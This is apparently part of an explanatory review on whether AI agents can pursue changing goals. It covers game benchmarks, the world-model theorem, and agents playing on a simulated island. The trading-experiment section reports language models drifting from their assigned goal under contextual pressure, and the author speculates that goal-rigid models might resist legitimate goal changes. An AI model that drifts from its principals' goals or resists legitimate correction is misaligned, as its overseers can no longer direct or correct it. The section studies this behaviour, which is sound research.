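The average hides how much the models' scores varied between games. Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so a few very low scores lower it sharply. They set human performance at 100 and raised any score below 1 to 1. Models made almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games and typically reached 10% to 30% of the human level in the others. A model with roughly this pattern, scoring 1 on a third of the games and 25 on the rest, would average 25^(2/3), or about 8.5.

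The result also comes from older models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The next version of Opus scored only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, and Astra scored 99.9% six months later, so the GameStore figure is not a reliable measure of the current gap between people and machines. The harness may also have contributed to the gap, since the models' main memory was a page of notes, much as in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness. But Astra's score doesn't show that the gap has closed, because ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player, while many casual games reward quick reactions.

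### Dropping an old goal

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 and AI GameStore has one fixed goal. Neither tests whether a model that has just learned to win a game can then lose it on purpose, or stop at a set score. SIMA 2 received many different instructions within the same game, but they were for things players ordinarily do, such as gathering wood or fighting a spider.

A trading experiment comes closer, because it changes the goal while the environment stays the same. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, they told the model that the fund's real goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it owned, but that it should first maximise profit until the fund reached a certain value. After that, the model was supposed to buy shares in low-emission companies and sell shares in high-emission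 ones. It had to check the fund's value and detect for itself when to switch.

The researchers measured two kinds of failure, which they call goal drift. A model could keep buying the wrong shares, or it could fail to sell those it already had. For purchases, the score is

φ_b − φ_e,

where φ_e is the share of its budget that the model invested in line with its real goal, and φ_b is the share it invested that way when it had never pursued anything else. If a model invests 80% of its budget correctly without the detour and 60% after it, its drift is 0.2. Investing more than usual in line with the goal counts as no drift.

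All four models drifted more after pursuing profit for longer, some much more than others. The researchers found that drift went along with a growing tendency to continue patterns as the record of past events got longer. A side effect of learning in context is that a model can also learn to keep doing whatever its history contains, even when that no longer serves a purpose.

Arike and colleagues also tested whether models would keep a goal they had not been told to change when emails and news articles favoured the opposite one. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was lower emissions. Telling the model that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

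A model that follows the stronger instruction and ignores all pressure to change its goal might also be slower to accept a legitimate change, though the experiments don't test this. The models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how often current models drift. The change of goal was also easier than switching from winning to losing, because the model only had to trade different shares and didn't need any new skill.

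Starting a new conversation removes an old goal from a language model's memory, but it also removes what the model has learned about the environment. A summary could preserve that knowledge if it recorded facts about the environment rather than instructions for the old goal. After a few games of Frostbite played for points, the model's notes might say "always enter the finished igloo", which would ruin an attempt to finish with exactly 300 points. A note that entering the first igloo earns 2,400 points would be useful for either goal.

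## What general, flexible goal pursuit would require

Facts about an environment stay useful when the goal changes. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that an agent must know such facts if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals in that environment. Their proof needs a precise definition of general ability, and most existing definitions were not designed for changing goals.

### Three definitions of general ability

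The best-known definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they drew on ten informal definitions, mostly by psychologists, to arrive at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment μ whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

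By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and badly in all the others. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher.

Legg and Hutter also had to decide how the agent learns its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would require the agent to understand language. They chose to convey the goal through reward, which comes from the environment, so Frostbite played for points and Frostbite played to lose are two environments. The measure therefore covers every goal that a computable reward can express, but its single score doesn't distinguish skill with new goals from skill with new rules. The agent also has to discover each goal from its rewards. A measure of flexibility within one game would have to keep the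 rules fixed and sum only over reward functions.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls Υ only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the shortest programs. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for reasonable languages. But according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), someone could choose a language that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on whichever environment they pick. For example, a language with a one-word command for ordinary Frostbite would give that game an enormous weight. The formula therefore doesn't provide a neutral way to decide which goals matter most.

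François Chollet, the designer of ARC-AGI-3, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. This definition accounts for the DQN's 924 hours of practice, which a comparison of scores would leave out. It fits changes of goal less well, because someone who switches from trying to win a game to trying to lose it relies mainly on what they already know about the game. The measure discounts prior knowledge, so using that knowledge well adds little to their score.

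In 2023, David Abel and colleagues instead defined continual reinforcement learning as problems in which the best agents never stop learning. This definition captures the need to keep up with a changing world, but not flexibility about goals. A DQN could keep learning forever and still need someone to retrain it for each new goal, while a planner with a perfect model could switch goals without learning anything.

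### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, used a definition that isolates changes of goal. Their agent receives its goal as an input and acts in one environment with fixed rules, finitely many states and no reward function. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

The goals are formulas in temporal logic. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal combines several of these in a fixed order, and its depth, n, is the number of parts. A composite goal can be met by completing any one of several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

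The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds).

This has to hold for every composite goal up to depth n. If δ is 0.04 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 48% of the time.

Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of any such agent contains a world model. An experimenter who can only give the agent goals and see which actions it chooses can estimate every transition probability P(s′ | s, a), with an error of at most

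√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A slippery version of the five-square corridor shows how. Suppose a step right from square 3 reaches square 4 only 70% of the time, and the game no longer ends at squares 1 and 5, so the agent can always return to square 3. The experimenter doesn't know the 70% figure but can work it out from the agent's choices:

1. The experimenter gives the agent an either-or goal about ten attempts at the step. It may move right first and then succeed on at most k of the ten attempts, or move left first and then succeed on more than k.
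2. The agent's first move reveals which option it is aiming for. The experimenter needs nothing else, so the agent never has to make the ten attempts.
3. The experimenter raises k by one at a time until the first move changes from left to right.
4. If that happens at k*, the estimate is (k* − ½) / 10.

When k is 6, a perfect agent moves left, because it has a 65% chance of more than six successes. When k is 7, it moves right, because it has a 62% chance of at most seven. The estimate is therefore 6.5 / 10 = 0.65, close to the true 0.7. With ten attempts, the goal has a depth of 21, counting the first move, each return to square 3 and each outcome. For a perfect agent at that depth, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.14.

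Longer goals give better estimates. For a transition with P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.10 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.04 on goals up to depth 50, and at most about 0.03 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 on goals up to depth 1,001. So an agent that often fails at long goals may still need a more accurate model than one that nearly always succeeds at shorter ones.

The reason is that even a poor agent must choose the likelier option when the two probabilities differ enough. With δ = 0.5, it may choose an option with a chance as low as one in three. In 500 attempts at a step that works half the time, the chance of "at most k successes" rises from one in three to two in three as k increases by about ten. The agent must switch from one option to the other within that range, which is about 2% of the attempts.

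The agent needs to know much less about rare events. If an action has a particular result 1% of the time, the formula allows the agent with δ = 0.04 and n = 50 an error of 0.02, twice the probability itself. A Frostbite player with modest goals could similarly ignore something that rarely happens.

An agent that pursues only immediate goals may not need a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect choices by such an agent can reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. The agent has to know which action is most likely to reach the goal at the next step, but not how likely it is to do so. For instance, if all actions have the same effect, every choice is perfect whatever that effect is.

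They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then queried them with goals of different lengths. With the longest training and a depth setting of 50, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.034 on average, compared with 0.157 for the shortest training. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the procedure still worked. These agents had been designed to learn a world model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, but it is not evidence that a network without a built-in model acquires one.

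### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't handle long and varied goals without storing a representation of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently just by reacting to it. Methods without an explicit world model, such as Q-learning, may still produce an agent that handles such goals, but its weights will have to contain the same information as a world model. Designers who avoid world models because the real world is hard to model would then face the same difficulty in another form.

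The theorem does not prove that the agent uses this information to plan. A network could respond well to all the goals in the theorem and still have no way to receive or act on a different kind of goal. The theorem also does not apply to the DQN, which has a long time horizon but pursues only one goal.

In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, a model must be able to predict what happens next. A well-known theorem from 1970 has a similar-sounding conclusion, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But Richens and colleagues point out that under the 1970 theorem, almost any fixed policy counts as a model, including one that takes the same action in every state.

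*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the earlier result's assumptions. One is that the agent never chooses at random. The result still holds for agents that do, but only if δ is below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options always does at least half as well as the best possible agent, so it could meet the standard for δ = 0.5 without knowing anything.

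The other assumption was that the agent sees the whole state. If the agent in the slippery corridor can't tell which square it is on, it can wander at random and will eventually make ten attempts from square 3 without noticing. Wandering is as good as any other strategy because nothing penalises delay. The agent needs knowledge only for its first move, when it must judge which number of successes is more likely.

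Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive. It depends on goals that refer to squares the agent can't see. If goals could refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that observes nothing could be perfect without knowing how the corridor works. Penalizing delay might also make the result false. The extension is therefore weaker evidence about real agents, which usually have to act quickly on what they can see.

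Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. "At most seven successes in ten attempts" can be met by 968 different sequences of successes and failures. The new proof uses goals that can be met by only two, such as three successes in a row or a single failure. In the slippery corridor, three successes in a row have a 34% chance and one failure has a 30% chance, so a perfect agent aims for the successes. If the first option is four successes in a row, its chance drops to 24%, so the agent aims for the failure. These two choices place the true probability of success between 0.68 and 0.72. For agents that don't choose at random, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

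### Why new rules demand more knowledge than new goals

Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must know what causes what. Adapting to new goals requires less knowledge, because an agent that knows the transition probabilities can plan for any goal, and those probabilities don't always reveal causes.

In Frostbite, a jump onto a white floe turns the floe blue and adds a piece to the igloo. An agent that knows the two always happen together can plan for any goal in the game. But if someone altered the game so that the floes stayed white, the igloo would stop growing if the colour change adds the piece, and grow as before if the jump causes both directly. Both explanations predict the same events in the original game, so an agent can't use that game's transition probabilities to choose between them.

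An agent that could experiment with the altered game would need only a few jumps to find out. The extra knowledge matters when the agent has to succeed on its first attempt.

### Six requirements

The theorem concerns what an agent must know, but flexible goal pursuit also depends on how the agent receives goals and what it does with its knowledge. Together with the ways in which real systems fail, this suggests six requirements:

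1. A way to express the goal. Ordinary language covers more goals than temporal logic but is less exact.
2. Knowledge that isn't tied to one goal, including details that no earlier goal needed.
3. A way to turn the goal into action, through planning, earlier practice with many goals, or both.
4. Exploration. The theorem assumes an agent that is already competent throughout its environment. A real agent has to visit the places that future goals might depend on, or learn about them from someone else.
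5. Memory. The agent needs it for goals that depend on what has already happened, for parts of the state it can't currently see, and for lessons from earlier attempts.
6. The ability to invent goals. An agent that can't foresee what people will ask of it has to decide for itself what is worth practising.

Not every task requires all six abilities. An agent that already knows Frostbite well could aim for 300 points without exploring further or inventing a goal. Inventing goals matters most before anyone has set one, and it is the hardest ability to test because a test normally includes a goal.

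### Agents without a task

Researchers at MIT avoided this problem by giving an agent no task. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, in control of a body on a simulated island with platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent read text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour, the software reset the island and cleared the agent's context, but the agent kept its written notes.

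Thirteen copies of the agent each spent 30 hours there. They built towers, climbed, tested how thrown objects move, and used the ring and the rock for versions of basketball and bowling. They also developed different habits. One never got onto a raised platform. Instead, in each of 25 consecutive sessions, it drew a figure on the ground, such as a butterfly, an anchor or a sailboat.

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play that they took from older research on people and animals:

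- The agents made up unnecessary rules. One tried to circle a monument by hopping between eight cubes without touching the ground.
- They returned to old activities in new forms, such as a throwing game that grew into juggling.
- They engaged in make-believe. One arranged cubes as a clock and stood among them as the hour hand.
- They pursued goals for their own sake and readily revised them. One cancelled its own juggling record after working out that the catches had been too quick to be real.

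The experience also helped with goals that the researchers set later. They gave the 13 agents, and 13 others with no notes about the island, one hour for each of four tasks:

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 succeeded | 2 of 13 succeeded |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
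| Throw a block onto the highest point without climbing | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

The model's weights were the same in both groups, so the difference came from the notes. The island has enough cubes for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard creates more. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's notes, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its other scores stayed the same. Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed.

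Some notes made agents perform worse. One agent had written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this false belief. An agent that gathers knowledge for goals it can't foresee may let a mistake like this affect how it pursues all of them.

Whether the agents played depends on the definition. Their behaviour fits the four signs, but Cloos and colleagues leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything. Older accounts also describe play as voluntary, and these agents had a lot of encouragement. They had a file describing them as curious and easily bored, and whenever they stopped, they received an automatic message to continue doing whatever they wanted. Without the hourly resets, they tended to become idle after a few hours.

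Five agents without the character description file, and with shorter instructions, took up a similar range of activities, so the file can't explain everything. But they still received the automatic messages. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did much less, even with the full instructions, and only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. The choice of activities may also strongly reflect human writing, which often describes games such as bowling and basketball. The later tests are stronger evidence than the resemblance to play, because the agents could not have read about this island.

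### Built-in structure or richer training

Researchers disagree about where such flexibility comes from. Lake and colleagues emphasised the knowledge that people bring to a new situation, and doubted that an ordinary network could acquire it just by training on many related tasks. The best evidence for building such knowledge into a system is EMPA, whose designers gave it a language for describing games.

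In *Flexibility in Neural Network Models*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, Lampinen attributes networks' inflexibility to the way people train them. Nothing in 900 hours of training on one game requires a network to be flexible. He recommends larger models, richer environments, and training on many tasks so that the network learns how to adapt. He points out that people need practice too, since much of education is meant to help students learn efficiently and apply what they know in new situations.

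One of Lampinen's examples shows how the environment matters. He and his colleagues trained two networks to follow the same instructions for choosing an object, such as "get the red horse", then tested them on new combinations of colour and shape. The network that walked to the object in a simulated world got every new combination right. The network that picked between two objects in a still image did better than chance but made many mistakes. Lampinen suggests that the walking agent had more varied experience of each instruction and more time before it had to choose.

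Stronger evidence for training came later, partly from Lake himself. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested whether a standard transformer could combine newly learned words as people do. Someone who understands "jump twice" and learns what "skip" means can also understand "skip twice". In the experiment, 25 people saw 14 instructions in an invented language, each paired with the row of coloured circles it stood for. They were then asked for the meanings of ten new instructions and were right 80.7% of the time.

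The network trained on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own words and rules. In the test, its weights were fixed and it received the same 14 examples as the people. It answered correctly 82.4% of the time. On answers longer than any in the examples, it scored 77.8%, compared with 72.5% for people.

The close match is partly by design, because Lake and Baroni had included typical human mistakes in the training at about the rate people make them. The most successful network got every answer right when it gave its most probable response instead of a random sample, which is better evidence of ability. Nothing in its architecture was specific to combining words, but the researchers supplied that structure through the training tasks by designing thousands of practice languages around the skill. The same is true of the network that Lampinen and McClelland taught to switch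 from winning at cards to losing.

The world-model theorem doesn't favour either side, because it requires the agent to have the knowledge but doesn't specify how the agent got it. More recent results favour training. General-purpose language models can now learn the games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than most people, and nobody gave them a special language for describing games. These results are weaker evidence about how people become flexible, because even GPT-3 had learned from far more text than a person could experience. Children manage with much less, and Lampinen allows that some of the difference may be learning over the course of evolution, which would amount to built-in structure for an individual child.
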